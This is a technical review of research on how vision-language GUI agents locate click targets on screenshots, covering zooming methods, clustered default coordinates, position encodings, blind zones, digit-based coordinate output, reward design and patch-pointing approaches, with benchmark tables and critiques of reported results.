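*Visual Test-time Scaling for GUI Agent Grounding* (Luo, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2025) describes RegionFocus, a method in which the model zooms only after something seems to have gone wrong. On a live website, the trigger is a click that had no effect or an action that the agent keeps repeating. On a still image, the program draws a pink star at the predicted point and asks the model whether the point is correct. If the answer is no, the model gives a new point of interest, and the program cuts four regions of fixed proportions around it. The model gives one answer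 per region, the program draws the answers on the screenshot as stars, and the model picks one. Each trigger therefore takes six model calls: one for the point, four for the regions and one for the choice.

Large models gained more from RegionFocus than small ones did. Qwen2.5-VL improved by 13.8 points with 72 billion parameters and by 5.3 points with 7 billion. The self-check probably explains part of the difference, because a model that can't detect its own errors gets little benefit from a second attempt. The 7-billion-parameter models rejected their first answer on 33% of the screenshots, although about two thirds or more of their answers were wrong. The 72-billion-parameter models rejected 60%, which is close to their error rate.

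A weak model can still improve a lot if another model makes up for what it lacks. In *Generalist Scanner Meets Specialist Locator*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) combined Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general model, with the small OS-Atlas-4B. Gemini divided the screen into nine cells, rated each for relevance and subdivided the best ones. OS-Atlas then gave a point inside the remaining region, and Gemini checked a small crop around it. Together they hit 35.7% of the targets, compared with 2.0% for Gemini alone and 3.7% for OS-Atlas alone.

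Commercial agents can zoom as a separate action. When a developer turns on zoom in Claude's computer use tool, the model can view part of the screen at higher resolution before it clicks. Anthropic recommends this for dense interfaces. Its with-tools scores on ScreenSpot-Pro measure something similar.

The table compares the methods on ScreenSpot-Pro. The fifth column gives the net reduction in misses, which is a fairer comparison than points gained because the starting scores differ so much.

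| Method | Model | One look | With the method | Fall in misses | Calls per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReGround | OS-Atlas-7B | 18.9% | 40.2% | 26% | 2 |
| ScreenSeekeR | OS-Atlas-7B with GPT-4o | 18.9% | 48.1% | 36% | Varies |
| RegionFocus | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26.8% | 32.1% | 7% | 2, plus 6 if triggered |
| RegionFocus | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.8% | 61.6% | 26% | 2, plus 6 if triggered |
| MVP | GTA1-7B | 49.8% | 61.7% | 24% | 5 |
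| MVP | Qwen3-VL-32B | 55.3% | 74.0% | 42% | 3 |
| Cropping tool and Python | Claude Mythos Preview | 79.3% | 93.0% | 66% | Not published |
| Cropping tool and Python | Claude Mythos 5 | 87.3% | 90.7% | 27% | Not published |

In a single look, Qwen3-VL-32B scored almost the same as the version a quarter of its size, 55.3% against 55.0%. The larger model was ahead only with MVP, which narrows the search area, scoring 74.0% against 65.3%.

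Most of the benefit of zooming comes from the first crop. A single fixed crop at double width and height raised Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy to 73.9%. Wang and colleagues built a system that estimates the target's size, chooses the zoom to match, compares two chains of crops and checks its own answers, which raised accuracy to 75.9%. It used more than three times as many visual tokens as the fixed crop and took about four times as long when the calls ran one after another. For an agent that clicks hundreds of times, two points would seldom justify the slowdown.

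### When the crop makes things worse

If the first prediction is wrong, a crop centred on it may not contain the target, and then the second prediction can't succeed. *GUI-Lens* (2026) criticises click-centred zooming in general for this. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the instruction was "delete file or folder" and the first prediction landed near a code editor in the background. ReGround cropped that part of the screen and chose a file tab, but the right button was in a file window elsewhere. ScreenSeekeR found the button because GPT-4o had suggested searching the file window.

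Crops that leave out the target account for only about half of the failures that remain after zooming, however. When Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B an enlarged crop around its first answer, it still missed 618 of the 1,581 targets in ScreenSpot-Pro. In 322 of these cases, the crop contained the target but the model clicked something else. A perfect crop, centred on the true target, corrected only 287 of the model's 787 original misses and turned 50 correct answers into wrong ones. More than half of the original misses therefore had some cause that a better view doesn't fix, such as confusing two similar elements, which a later section discusses.

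The 50 new errors come from lost context. A crop can cut off the panel title or neighbouring labels that distinguish one "Apply" button from another. Spreadsheets are the clearest example, because only the column and row headers identify a cell, and a tight crop leaves them out. Wang and colleagues had the model locate the two headers separately, then combined the column header's horizontal position with the row header's vertical position.

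Liu and colleagues tested how much zoom is enough, using crops centred on the true target. Accuracy generally peaked when the crop kept between 6% and 25% of the screen, and fell when it kept less. For errors that cropping corrected, the target typically needed to cover only 0.32% of the cropped image. The average ScreenSpot-Pro target reaches that size when the crop keeps about a fifth of the screen's area. Targets that already covered more than 2% of the full screen generally became harder to hit after cropping. Suitable crops corrected 24.1% of the errors and made 1.3% of the right answers wrong, but a program that doesn't know where the target is would do worse.

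Zooming on every click is a bad policy for ordinary software. In *UI-Zoomer*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested DiMo-GUI, an earlier method that always crops repeatedly, on ScreenSpot-v2, where targets are large. Accuracy fell from 81.8% to 77.2%, and the run took 6 hours and 43 minutes instead of 36 minutes.

Tang and colleagues' own method zooms only when the model seems unsure. The model predicts eight boxes, and the method adds a measure of how much they overlap to the model's average confidence in the digits it wrote. If the total is high enough, the method accepts the most popular box. Otherwise it crops the screen, making the crop larger the more the predictions disagree, and the model answers once more. The method raised UI-Venus-7B, an open model trained for clicking, from 94.0% to 94.9% on ScreenSpot-v2, so zooming no longer lowered its accuracy there. It also raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B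 from 27.6% to 41.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro. The eight predictions add computation even on easy clicks. Tang and colleagues also adjusted the threshold for each model and benchmark, so a developer with new software should expect somewhat smaller gains.

Another safeguard is to keep the first answer unless the second one looks better. Wang and colleagues' system draws a red circle at each candidate point and asks the model whether the circle is on the right element. Where two chains of crops gave different answers and exactly one was right, Qwen3-VL-8B picked the right one 78% of the time, compared with 63% for always trusting the better chain. The check is still far from perfect, since the model that made the mistake also judges it.

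### Tiles and coordinate grids

Anthropic tested two popular tricks on Claude in May 2026, and neither consistently improved click accuracy. One was to split the screenshot into tiles, such as quadrants, and send them separately. The other was to draw a grid with coordinates over the image so that the model could read off a position. Anthropic published no figures and warned that results may vary, so this is weaker evidence than the studies above, but the company has a strong incentive to find simple ways to make Claude's clicks more accurate.

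A crop around the model's first answer discards most of the screen, while a set of tiles keeps all of it, which may explain why their results differ. With tiles, the model still has to consider every candidate, some tiles contain no target but may contain something similar, and tile edges can separate a control from its label. This explanation fits Wang and colleagues' finding that enlarging the whole screen gained almost nothing. Anthropic doesn't say how it made the tiles, but if it cut them from an already shrunken screenshot, they contained no extra detail either.

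The grid was meant to help the model convert a position into digits. In the experiment described earlier, a ruler of position markers did improve Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy, but researchers had trained the model to use the markers. A model given a grid drawn on the image has had no such training, and the grid's lines and numbers clutter the image and can cover small controls. Marks on the image work better for choosing between candidates. When Luo and colleagues drew earlier attempts on the screenshot as stars, their agent scored 43.2% on a set of web tasks, against 37.2% when it received the same points as written coordinates.

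### How much zooming still adds

By September 2026, the best models needed zooming much less. GPT-6 Astra, for example, already finds more than nine in ten targets without it, so zooming can't add much, particularly as some of the remaining misses are unrelated to target size.

Sharper input probably accounts for part of the change. A 24-pixel target on a 3840-pixel-wide screen would be at most 10 pixels wide in the screenshots Anthropic sent to Mythos Preview, and 16 in the larger ones it sent to Mythos 5. Tools added 13.7 points to Mythos Preview's score but only 3.4 to Mythos 5's, as expected if cropping mainly made up for lost detail. But the two models differ in more than image size, so it's unclear how much of the change is due to resolution. Claude Opus 4.7 accepts images as large as those Mythos 5 received, and tools still added 8.1 points to its score.

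Anthropic reports a "meaningful quality lift" for Opus 4.7 when screenshots are 1920 by 1080 instead of 1280 by 720. This is consistent with the finding that enlarging a whole screenshot doesn't help, because sending a larger original preserves detail that shrinking would have removed, while stretching a full-size image only spreads the same detail over more tokens. However, each widescreen screenshot 2,576 pixels wide uses about 4,800 visual tokens, three times the older models' maximum, whereas zooming uses extra tokens only when the model does it.

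Smaller open-weight models still have much more to gain from zooming. The most accurate model in Liu and colleagues' November 2026 comparison, Qwen3.5-27B, hit 70.1% of ScreenSpot-Pro's targets in one look. For a model at that level on a high-resolution screen, cropping once around the first answer improves accuracy with little extra compute. On a web page with large buttons, a second look adds little for any model. With a fixed crop, Qwen3-VL-32B went from 94.7% to 95.4% on ScreenSpot-v2, or nine more targets out of 1,272.

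Developers who control the screen can often avoid the problem by enlarging the controls. Anthropic recommends browser zoom or the system's display scaling, and says that even a modest increase in size improves reliability disproportionately. For very small targets, such as system tray icons, it suggests keyboard shortcuts or moving between controls with the Tab key, which need no coordinates.

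## Why do wrong coordinates cluster in the same places?

When a vision-language model can't locate things in an image, its answers cluster around a few coordinates, whatever the screenshot shows. Tao and colleagues showed this in October 2025 with two open models, the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. They left the screenshots and instructions of ScreenSpot-Pro unchanged but shuffled the visual position encodings, which give the model the position of each image patch.

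With shuffled encodings, the average distance between predictions was 0.16 of the image's diagonal for both models. With normal encodings, it was 0.40 for the smaller model and 0.44 for the larger one.

The paper's benchmark for random guessing, 0.52, is too high. It is the average distance between two random points in a square, measured in side lengths rather than diagonals. As a share of the diagonal, the average is about 0.37 in a square and 0.36 on a 16:9 screen. The shuffled predictions are still less than half as far apart as random points, so the main finding holds.

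The figures for normal encodings, 0.40 and 0.44, are harder to interpret. The paper defines the distance as that between repeated runs on one screenshot, but a model that always picks its most probable digit gives the same answer every time, so the distance would be zero. The figures are therefore probably distances between answers to different screenshots of the same size. If so, they are not a like-for-like control.

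Counting the numbers the models wrote gives clearer evidence. The table lists the five numbers that appeared most often as either a horizontal or a vertical coordinate, and how many times each appeared.

| Rank | 7B, normal | 7B, shuffled | 3B, normal | 3B, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1024 (296) | 1024 (902) | 1024 (397) | 1024 (591) |
| 2 | 105 (54) | 1234 (582) | 1056 (82) | 1056 (426) |
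| 3 | 10 (35) | 567 (580) | 356 (73) | 568 (184) |
| 4 | 2048 (26) | 672 (270) | 35 (44) | 1000 (182) |
| 5 | 2058 (26) | 368 (266) | 36 (39) | 238 (159) |

These models' wrong answers seem to cluster around certain numbers more than certain places on the screen. The 7B model wrote 1234 and 567 almost equally often, so most of them probably come from a single answer, (1234, 567). Those are the digits from one to seven in order, the kind of dummy value people put in examples. The other frequent number, 1024, is a common image width. Qwen2.5-VL gives positions in pixels, so 1024 is slightly right of the middle on a screen 1920 pixels wide but only about a quarter of the way across one 3840 pixels wide.

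### Do ordinary errors look the same?

Tao and colleagues explain the clustering with a simple causal model,

Y = g(X, P, S),

where Y is the predicted coordinate, X is the image and instruction, P is the position signal, and S is the model's habits with numbers, such as a preference for certain digits. When P is reliable, it outweighs S. When P is weak, the model still has to write something, and S decides what. They argue that large screenshots weaken P without any shuffling, so the experiment exaggerates something that already happens on high-resolution screens.

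Shuffling destroys all the information in the encodings, though, while a large screenshot leaves them in order. The best evidence that ordinary errors resemble those under shuffling is that 1024 is the most frequent number even with normal encodings. If those counts cover one pass through the 1,581 targets, up to 19% of the 7B model's answers and 25% of the 3B model's contain 1024, far more than real targets could explain. But the 7B model's ten most frequent numbers with shuffling and its ten without it share only 1024 and 200.

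The causal account also predicts that normal answers bunch together more as screens get larger, but the distances show no steady trend with image size. For the 7B model, the average distance was 0.21 at 1920 by 1080, 0.50 at 3840 by 2160 and 0.34 at 6016 by 3384. The drop above 3840 by 2160 fits the prediction, but the answers were closest together on the smallest screens. On those screens, the 3B model's normal answers were even closer together (0.12) than its shuffled ones (0.20). Some sizes may have few screenshots, so part of this could be noise.

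When Qwen2.5-VL gives wrong coordinates near the right edge of a 3840 by 2160 screenshot, too little practice writing such large coordinates is a likelier cause than a failure of its rotary position encoding. Rotary encodings can fail on long inputs. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) describes language models that stopped retrieving information at 16,000 tokens, beyond their training length, and recovered substantially when the researchers adjusted the encoding. The screenshot comes to about 10,500 visual tokens, but Qwen2.5-VL's encoding numbers rows and columns separately, so the numbers rise by only 137 across the image, well within the range the model was trained on with text.

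A more natural example of lost position information comes from a programming error. In *Decoupling What from Where* (2026), a small study of the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, a silent fault made the software number the image tokens in one long sequence instead of by row and column. The model's hit rate on recorded taps and swipes was 0.298, against 0.390 for the baseline, and restoring the numbering removed the deficit. The researchers inferred the cause from the library's source code and a control run. Without the two-dimensional layout, the model therefore lost about a quarter of its hits. It probably kept the rest because the vision encoder still supplied some position information.

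### Subtracting the favourite digits

Tao and colleagues used the shuffled model to correct the normal one, in a method they call Vision-PE Shuffle Guidance (VPSG). It needs no retraining. The program runs the model normally and, in parallel, several times with differently shuffled encodings. The shuffled runs reveal which digits the model prefers when it has no usable position. For each possible digit v, the program computes

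score(v) = log p(v) − α × average of log q(v),

where p(v) is the digit's probability in the normal run, q(v) is its probability in a shuffled run, and the average covers all the shuffled runs. The digit with the highest score wins. Commas and brackets keep their normal probabilities.

Suppose the normal run gives "1" a probability of 40% and "6" a probability of 30%, while the shuffled runs give them 60% and 5%. With α at 0.55, the scores are −0.64 for "1" and 0.44 for "6", so the model writes "6". In one of the paper's examples, the target in a PowerPoint screenshot was centred at (659, 857). The uncorrected model put the horizontal coordinate at 1024, and VPSG moved the answer to the exact centre.

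The formula also rewards digits that have a very low probability in the shuffled runs, even if they are unlikely in the normal run. A digit with a probability of 1% in the normal run and 0.01% in the shuffled ones would score 0.46 and beat the "6". VPSG limits this risk by correcting the first digit of each coordinate most strongly. α is 0.55 for the first digit, 0.22 for the second, 0.088 for the third and 0.035 for the fourth, and it returns to 0.55 at the start of the vertical coordinate. The first digit moves the click furthest, and predictions are usually less certain for later digits, so correcting those strongly could easily make a good answer worse.

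VPSG raised the 3B model's score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 11.6% to 13.3%, or about 27 more targets, and the 7B model's from 18.5% to 19.1%, or about ten more. With the same α for every digit, the 7B model scored 18.2%, slightly worse than with no correction. The parallel runs added 45% to the time per target for the 3B model and 31% for the 7B model. Tao and colleagues searched for the best α and decay but mention no separate set of examples for the search, so the true gains may be smaller. Their uncorrected score for the 7B model is also eight to nine points lower than the scores Luo and colleagues and Tang and colleagues reported for the same model.

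The 7B model missed nearly 1,300 targets before the correction, so a net gain of ten is tiny. Default numbers may cause few of the misses. Alternatively, they may be common but appear mostly when the model has no better answer, so removing one default just leads to another wrong number. The frequency of 1024 in ordinary runs makes the second explanation more plausible, but the paper has no test that separates the two.

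### Giving the model reference positions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues address the cause instead, by strengthening the link between positions and numbers during training. Their RULER tokens, the numbered position markers described earlier, build on language models' existing ability to find a token with a matching position and copy it. The same markers work for horizontal and vertical positions because each patch is square. Even on an 8K screen with a marker at every second patch, they add only 68 tokens, a 0.2% increase.

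Their other change, interleaved MRoPE (I-MRoPE), is the more balanced position encoding that Qwen3-VL also adopted. They tested both changes by training new models with the open LLaVA-NeXT framework, and tested the markers alone by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B. All the training data came from websites, at lower resolutions than the screens in ScreenSpot-Pro.

| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro | ScreenSpot-v2 |
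|---|---|---|
| New model, one position number per token | 26.8% | 83.1% |
| New model, MRoPE | 29.2% | 84.0% |
| New model, I-MRoPE | 29.4% | 84.5% |
| New model, I-MRoPE and RULER | 32.1% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 34.6% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned with RULER | 37.2% | 89.0% |

With fine-tuning, the markers themselves raised the score by 2.6 points, from 34.6% to 37.2%. The paper's introduction gives a rise from 31.1%, but that is the score of another model, UGround-V1-7B, so the comparison isn't fair. Numbering rows and columns separately improved the new models' scores by 2.4 points. Balancing the two directions added 0.2 points, about three targets, which could easily be chance.

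The RULER paper presents its larger gains on ScreenSpot-Pro as a sign that the method helps with resolutions beyond the training range. The gains are larger in percentage points, but ScreenSpot-Pro also leaves more room to improve. For Qwen2.5-VL, the markers removed 4% of the misses on ScreenSpot-Pro and 7% on ScreenSpot-v2, so the evidence for a special benefit on large screens is weak. The spacing of the markers made no consistent difference, although closer markers should help if the hard part is adding a small number to a copied one. The paper measures only accuracy, so it is unknown whether the markers make wrong answers cluster less.

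### Blind zones

Models with intact encodings can still be much less accurate in some parts of the screen than in others. In *ScreenHaystack*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) moved the same small icons around ten screenshots of 3360 by 1924 pixels, testing 1,600 positions on each. The icon and the instruction stayed the same, so differences in accuracy came mainly from the position. All five models had "blind zones" where accuracy dropped sharply, in different places for each model. Qwen3-VL-32B was weak in a band near the middle of the screen, while GTA1-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B were weak over much of the right side.

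The last two columns of the table give accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro, taking each model's worst fifth of positions as its blind zone.

| Model | Share of the screen with accuracy under 80% | Targets outside the blind zone | Targets inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8% | 52.9% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 46% | 54.7% | 47.6% |
| GTA1-7B | 46% | 49.0% | 34.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 63% | 40.9% | 30.6% |
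| UI-Venus-Ground-7B | 22% | 50.7% | 41.9% |

To test whether targets inside the zones were just harder, the team also shifted whole ScreenSpot-Pro screenshots horizontally or vertically, wrapping whatever left one edge around to the opposite one. Moving a target into a blind zone lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on average, and moving one out raised it by 8.1. Shifts that didn't cross the boundary changed accuracy by less than a point. This is strong evidence that position itself matters, but it doesn't show where the wrong clicks landed, so blind zones and favourite coordinates may be separate problems.

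Uneven training data can produce blind zones. Li, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on synthetic examples with no targets in a chosen range of horizontal positions, and it still scored 94.4% on a test that covered the whole screen. With a gap in vertical positions instead, it scored 95.3%. When they removed only the examples in a rectangle, restricting both coordinates at once, accuracy fell to 77.4%. This suggests that models learn the link between positions and numbers region by region, so blind zones can form even when the position encoding works. Real screens could cause the same problem because they have far more targets in menus and toolbars than elsewhere. Qwen3-VL already uses the interleaved encoding, so balancing height and width evidently doesn't prevent blind zones.

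Moving training targets into the model's blind zones helps a little. Ordinary fine-tuning on a public set of clicks raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 50.3% to 59.5%. Moving the targets to random places gave 60.4%, and moving them into the blind zones gave 61.5%.

### Models that answer (0, 0)

Some models return one fixed point on a large share of requests. Jahin and Parvez found that Llama-3.2-11B-Vision answered (0, 0), the top left corner, on more than 40% of the items in their spatial benchmark and 25% of those in ScreenSpot-Pro. Its click commands were well-formed each time, so parsing errors did not cause these answers. MiniCPM-V and the smallest PaliGemma 2 model also often answered near that corner. Jahin and Parvez also class the image centre as a possible default, but their clearest cases are all at (0, 0).

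An answer of (0, 0) may mean "don't know", and some systems give it a similar meaning by design. The prompt in *T2T Technical Report* (2026), which describes a method for turning video tutorials into training data, tells the model to return [0, 0] only when the target is not on the screen. For uncertain cases, a second request allows the model to report that the target is absent, so that it doesn't guess a position from typical layouts. Any program that acts on a model's coordinates should therefore check for (0, 0) before clicking, and an evaluator should count such answers separately from near misses.

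Guesses from typical layouts can also be right. When Jahin and Parvez replaced the screenshots with blank images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still hit 6.5% of the targets, compared with 22.0% with the real screenshots. Most of their screens are synthetic, with a toolbar at the top and a list on the left, so a guess based on the instruction alone sometimes lands on the target. Such guesses can slightly inflate a benchmark score.

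### How position reaches the numerals

Several studies in 2026 traced position through the layers of a model, mostly on photographs. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict each visual token's place in the image from its vector. In the vision encoders of the LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5 model families, the classifiers worked in the early layers but largely failed by the last. Position became readable again inside the language model, most clearly at layer 7 in InternVL and around layer 12 in LLaVA. Tokens at the four corners of the image kept a strong position signal throughout, and the language model may use them to determine where each row begins.

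The same researchers shuffled all the visual tokens just before they entered the language model. InternVL's score for drawing boxes fell from 72.6% to 4.7%, but its score for naming objects fell only from 83.3% to 81.2%. This fits Tao and colleagues' assumption that a model can lose an object's position while still recognizing it. Locating objects depended mostly on a few attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. Disabling the heads that mattered for naming objects also made the boxes less accurate, which suggests that the models identify an object before locating it.

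In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) find a larger role for the vision encoder than Schaumlöffel and colleagues do. They asked five models from the Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral families about rows and columns of three objects and swapped internal signals between pairs of images. The models' answers depended mainly on position information from the encoder, and the language model added only a secondary signal. The encoder's position information extended into the background around each object, and amplifying it across the whole image corrected up to 55% of the wrong answers on everyday photographs. The two papers may disagree because they tested different models, or because telling which of three objects is on the left needs much coarser information than drawing a box.

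Models seem to convert a location into digits very late in their processing. Juanico (2026), in *Readout ≠ Recovery*, identified the half of Qwen3-VL-4B's internal dimensions that contributed most to the coordinate digits and restricted their values at one layer at a time. This did no harm up to layer 24 of 36, but at layer 34 the share of objects the model located fell by 17 points, from 59%. Kimi-VL, which writes its boxes in another format, showed a weaker version of the same pattern.

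Juanico covered the object in the image and then restored these dimensions to their original values. This did not reliably bring back the right box unless about half of the dimensions were restored, and then it mattered little which ones. The parts that write the digits therefore do not compactly store the object's position. This may help explain why VPSG gains so little, since it changes the digits at the very end and cannot supply a position that the earlier layers failed to pass on. Jahin and Parvez intervened earlier, pushing the middle layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B toward the patterns that accompany correct answers, but the gain of 1.5 points was not statistically significant. None of this work examined favourite coordinates directly.

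### Frontier models

Nobody has demonstrated default-position bias in a leading commercial model. Tao and colleagues tested only models of up to 7 billion parameters, which they list as a limitation, and the largest model in the *ScreenHaystack* study had 32 billion. Jahin and Parvez tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5, but they report constant answers only for small open models.

Outsiders cannot shuffle the encodings of a commercial model, because that requires access to its internals, but they could run the moving-icon test, which needs only images and answers. The best models on ScreenSpot-Pro must rarely give default answers. GPT-6 Astra misses only 7.3% of the targets, so even if every miss were a default answer, that would be about one answer in fourteen.

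## Does writing positions as digits make models less accurate?

A language model's vocabulary lists the ten digits as separate tokens, with nothing to mark 7 as closer to 8 than to 1. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *BAMI* that this distorts what models learn. If a button's true horizontal position is 789, the answer 189 has one wrong digit and misses by 600 pixels, while 801 has three wrong digits and misses by only 12. They say that training on tokens minimises edit distance, the number of characters that would have to change, and so favours 189. They blame this for many of the clicks that land on a similar element far from the right one.

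### What the training loss rewards

The arithmetic is correct, but cross-entropy, the training loss described earlier, does not measure edit distance. Summed over the three digits, it equals −log p("789"), which depends only on the probability of the correct answer. Suppose two models both give 789 a probability of 60%, and one puts the remaining 40% on 189 while the other puts it on 801. Both have a loss of 0.51, so the loss doesn't favour 189, but it gives no credit for 801 being closer either. *PanoGrounder* (2025), which describes a system for locating objects in 3D scenes, makes the complaint more accurately by criticising cross-entropy for treating each digit as an independent category.

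The loss also penalizes uncertainty about the first digit. If a model splits its probability between 189 and 789, the full penalty for that uncertainty falls on the first digit. That digit is the easiest to learn, because it stays the same across a band of 100 units. A model that can locate a position to within about ten pixels usually gets the first digit right but can only guess at the last.

Models can learn from the examples which numbers are close together, even though the loss doesn't measure it. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer is correct. If the image leaves a few pixels of doubt, the correct answers to similar examples scatter over neighbouring numbers, so the model learns to spread its probability over 787 and 791, not 189. When a trained model does give 189 a high probability, it is probably because there is a second plausible button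 there.

Writing positions as digits can cause errors, though, when a button spans a round number. Suppose a model gives 60% probability to the correct button, with 35% on positions from 780 to 799 and 25% on positions from 800 upward, and 40% to a wrong button near 189. The most probable first digit is then 1, at 40%, because the correct button's probability is split between 7 and 8. A model that always writes the most probable digit will click the wrong button. How often this happens is unknown.

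If similar digits were a major cause of misses, many wrong answers would differ from the true coordinate in only one digit. Zhang and colleagues argue from the example of 789 and don't count such cases. Their remedy crops the image and has another model choose among several candidates. It doesn't change how positions are written or how the model is trained, so its success doesn't test the explanation.

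Other researchers have changed the loss itself. *PanoGrounder* adds a term for each digit,

extra loss = ω × Σ p(x) × |correct digit − x|,

where x runs over the ten digits and ω is a weight. For the two models above, the first digit adds 2.4ω if the stray 40% is on 189, and only 0.4ω if it is on 801. *IoU-PD* (2026) instead weights the digits by their place, so that the hundreds digit counts for more than the tens and ones.

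Such changes may matter less when training data is plentiful. According to *HyMobileAgent* (2026), a paper on phone agents, the *Phi-Ground Tech Report* (2025) found that simple normalised coordinates written as text did better at scale than special location tokens or losses that take position into account. The leading commercial models also return coordinates as numbers, and GPT-6 Astra hits 92.7% of the targets on ScreenSpot-Pro, so digits don't prevent high accuracy. But the laboratories don't publish their full training methods, and they probably use more than cross-entropy.

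### Rounding is a different problem

Zhang and colleagues also blame digits for clicks that land just beside the target, because a coordinate can't be more precise than its last digit. The effect is tiny. On a screen 3840 pixels wide, one unit of a 0 to 1000 scale is 3.84 pixels, so rounding moves a click by at most 1.92 pixels. The median target in ScreenSpot-Pro is 24 pixels on its shorter side, so its centre is 12 pixels from the nearest edge. Rounding can turn a hit into a miss only if the click was already within two pixels of the edge, and it can't produce the errors of tens or hundreds of pixels that the same paper reports.

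Coarser scales did cause misses. With SeeClick's two-decimal fractions, rounding alone could move a click on this screen by 19 pixels.

### Rewarding clicks that land

Reinforcement learning keeps the digits but scores the click instead of the text. The model gives several answers to the same request, a program checks where each one lands, and training makes the better answers more probable. Many groups use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others in its group:

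advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The simplest reward is 1 for a point inside the target's box and 0 for any other point. *BiGrounder* (2026) describes this as the usual main reward for training models to click. It removes the problem with 189 and 801, because if the button extends 20 pixels either side of 789, then 789 and 801 both earn 1 and 189 earns 0. But when every answer in a group misses, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that example, even if one answer missed by a pixel and another by half the screen.

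Tang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-G2*, give partial credit for near misses. Their model predicts a box, and the first part of the reward depends on how far the centre of that box is from the centre of the true one:

R = exp(−½ × [(dx/σx)² + (dy/σy)²]),

where dx and dy are the horizontal and vertical distances between the centres, σx is half the target's width and σy is half its height. This is a Gaussian, or bell curve, whose spread grows with the size of the target. The Submit button from the earlier examples is 120 pixels wide and 40 high, so σx is 60 and σy is 20. A prediction at the exact centre earns 1. One on the lower edge, directly below the centre, earns 0.61, and one five pixels below that edge earns 0.46 instead of nothing.

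The second part compares the boxes as wholes by replacing each with a bell curve and measuring how much the two curves overlap. A predicted box with the right centre but twice the width and height of the true one scores 0.8. The total reward is the sum of the two parts.

Tang and colleagues say that this gives the model guidance from anywhere on the screen. A point 100 pixels below the centre of Submit earns a reward of only 0.000004, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies tiny differences. The nearest of several bad misses can therefore still get a positive advantage.

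Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 100,000 examples raised its score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 26.8% to 47.5%. Several rewards were compared on the easier ScreenSpot-v2.

| Reward | ScreenSpot-v2 |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 88.8% |
| 1 if the centre is inside the target | 87.4% |
| 1 if the IoU is above 0.5 | 85.8% |
| Both hit-or-miss rewards | 86.5% |
| Gaussian, but 0 outside the target | 88.4% |
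| Gaussian everywhere | 93.3% |

Training with hit-or-miss rewards made the model worse, though such rewards have worked elsewhere. UI-R1-E-3B, from a project that Tang and colleagues list among those using hit-or-miss rewards, scored 89.5% on the same test, against 80.9% for the Qwen2.5-VL model of the same size. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates the advantage of the Gaussian reward.

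Some of the smaller differences may be noise. The paper tests a spread of half the target's size twice under different names, with scores of 93.3% and 91.4%. Either one of the descriptions is wrong or scores vary by about two points between runs. If scores vary that much, the 1.2-point drop from leaving out the comparison of whole boxes means little. The exact shape of the reward also seems unimportant on hard screens. SE-GUI-7B, trained with a reward based on plain distance, scored 47.3% on ScreenSpot-Pro, hitting three fewer targets than GUI-G2.

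The paper's headline result is a 24.7% relative gain over UI-TARS-72B, an open model with about ten times as many parameters. The scores are 47.5% and 38.1%, a difference of 9.4 percentage points.

### Pointing at patches instead

Other groups removed the digits altogether. A vision-language model already holds a vector for every square of the screenshot, so it can choose a square directly. In GUI-Actor, which Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-Actor*, built on Qwen2-VL and later on Qwen2.5-VL, a click on Submit works as follows:

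1. The model reads the screenshot and the instruction as usual and begins to write a click command. Where the coordinates would go, it writes a special "actor" token. The vector for this token in the last layer summarises what the model is looking for.
2. A small added network takes the vectors that the vision encoder produced for the screenshot, 1,334 of them in this example, and lets them exchange information. Squares that belong to the same button can then have similar vectors.
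3. Two more small networks convert the actor's vector into z and the vector of each square into zᵢ, so that the two kinds can be compared.
4. The program computes a score for each square, z · zᵢ / √d, where d is the length of the vectors, and converts the scores into shares a₁, a₂ and so on that add up to 1.
5. The squares with the largest shares mark where to click.

During training, every square that the target's box touches counts as correct. Submit touches ten squares, so each has a target share pᵢ of 0.1, and the loss is

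Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / aᵢ).

Any part of the button therefore counts as correct, whereas training on a single written point penalises clicks elsewhere on the button. The output also comes directly from the image, so the model never has to convert column 22 into pixel 616.

However, squares are much coarser than digits. If a 16-pixel icon straddles two 28-pixel squares, with 8 pixels in each, a click at the centre of either square misses the icon by 6 pixels. A program can reduce this error by averaging the positions of neighbouring squares, weighted by their shares.

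In June 2025, the 7-billion-parameter GUI-Actor scored 40.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro when built on Qwen2-VL and 44.6% when built on Qwen2.5-VL. UI-TARS-72B had scored 38.1%. Adding a separate model to check the best candidates, each marked with a red circle, raised GUI-Actor's scores to 44.2% and 47.7%.

One experiment left Qwen2-VL-7B unchanged and trained only the added parts, about 100 million parameters. The model hit 1.6% of the targets when it wrote coordinates and 22.9% with the added parts. It must already have recognised many of the targets it missed when writing coordinates, which is strong evidence that converting locations to numbers held it back.

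*V2P* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later refined the method by giving more weight to the squares near the target's centre and penalising attention outside the target. The model scored 50.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 47.5% without the centre weighting and 44.3% without either change. The last score is almost exactly GUI-Actor's result on the same base model. The centre weighting helped most on small targets, where it added 7.4 points, but slightly lowered the score on large ones.

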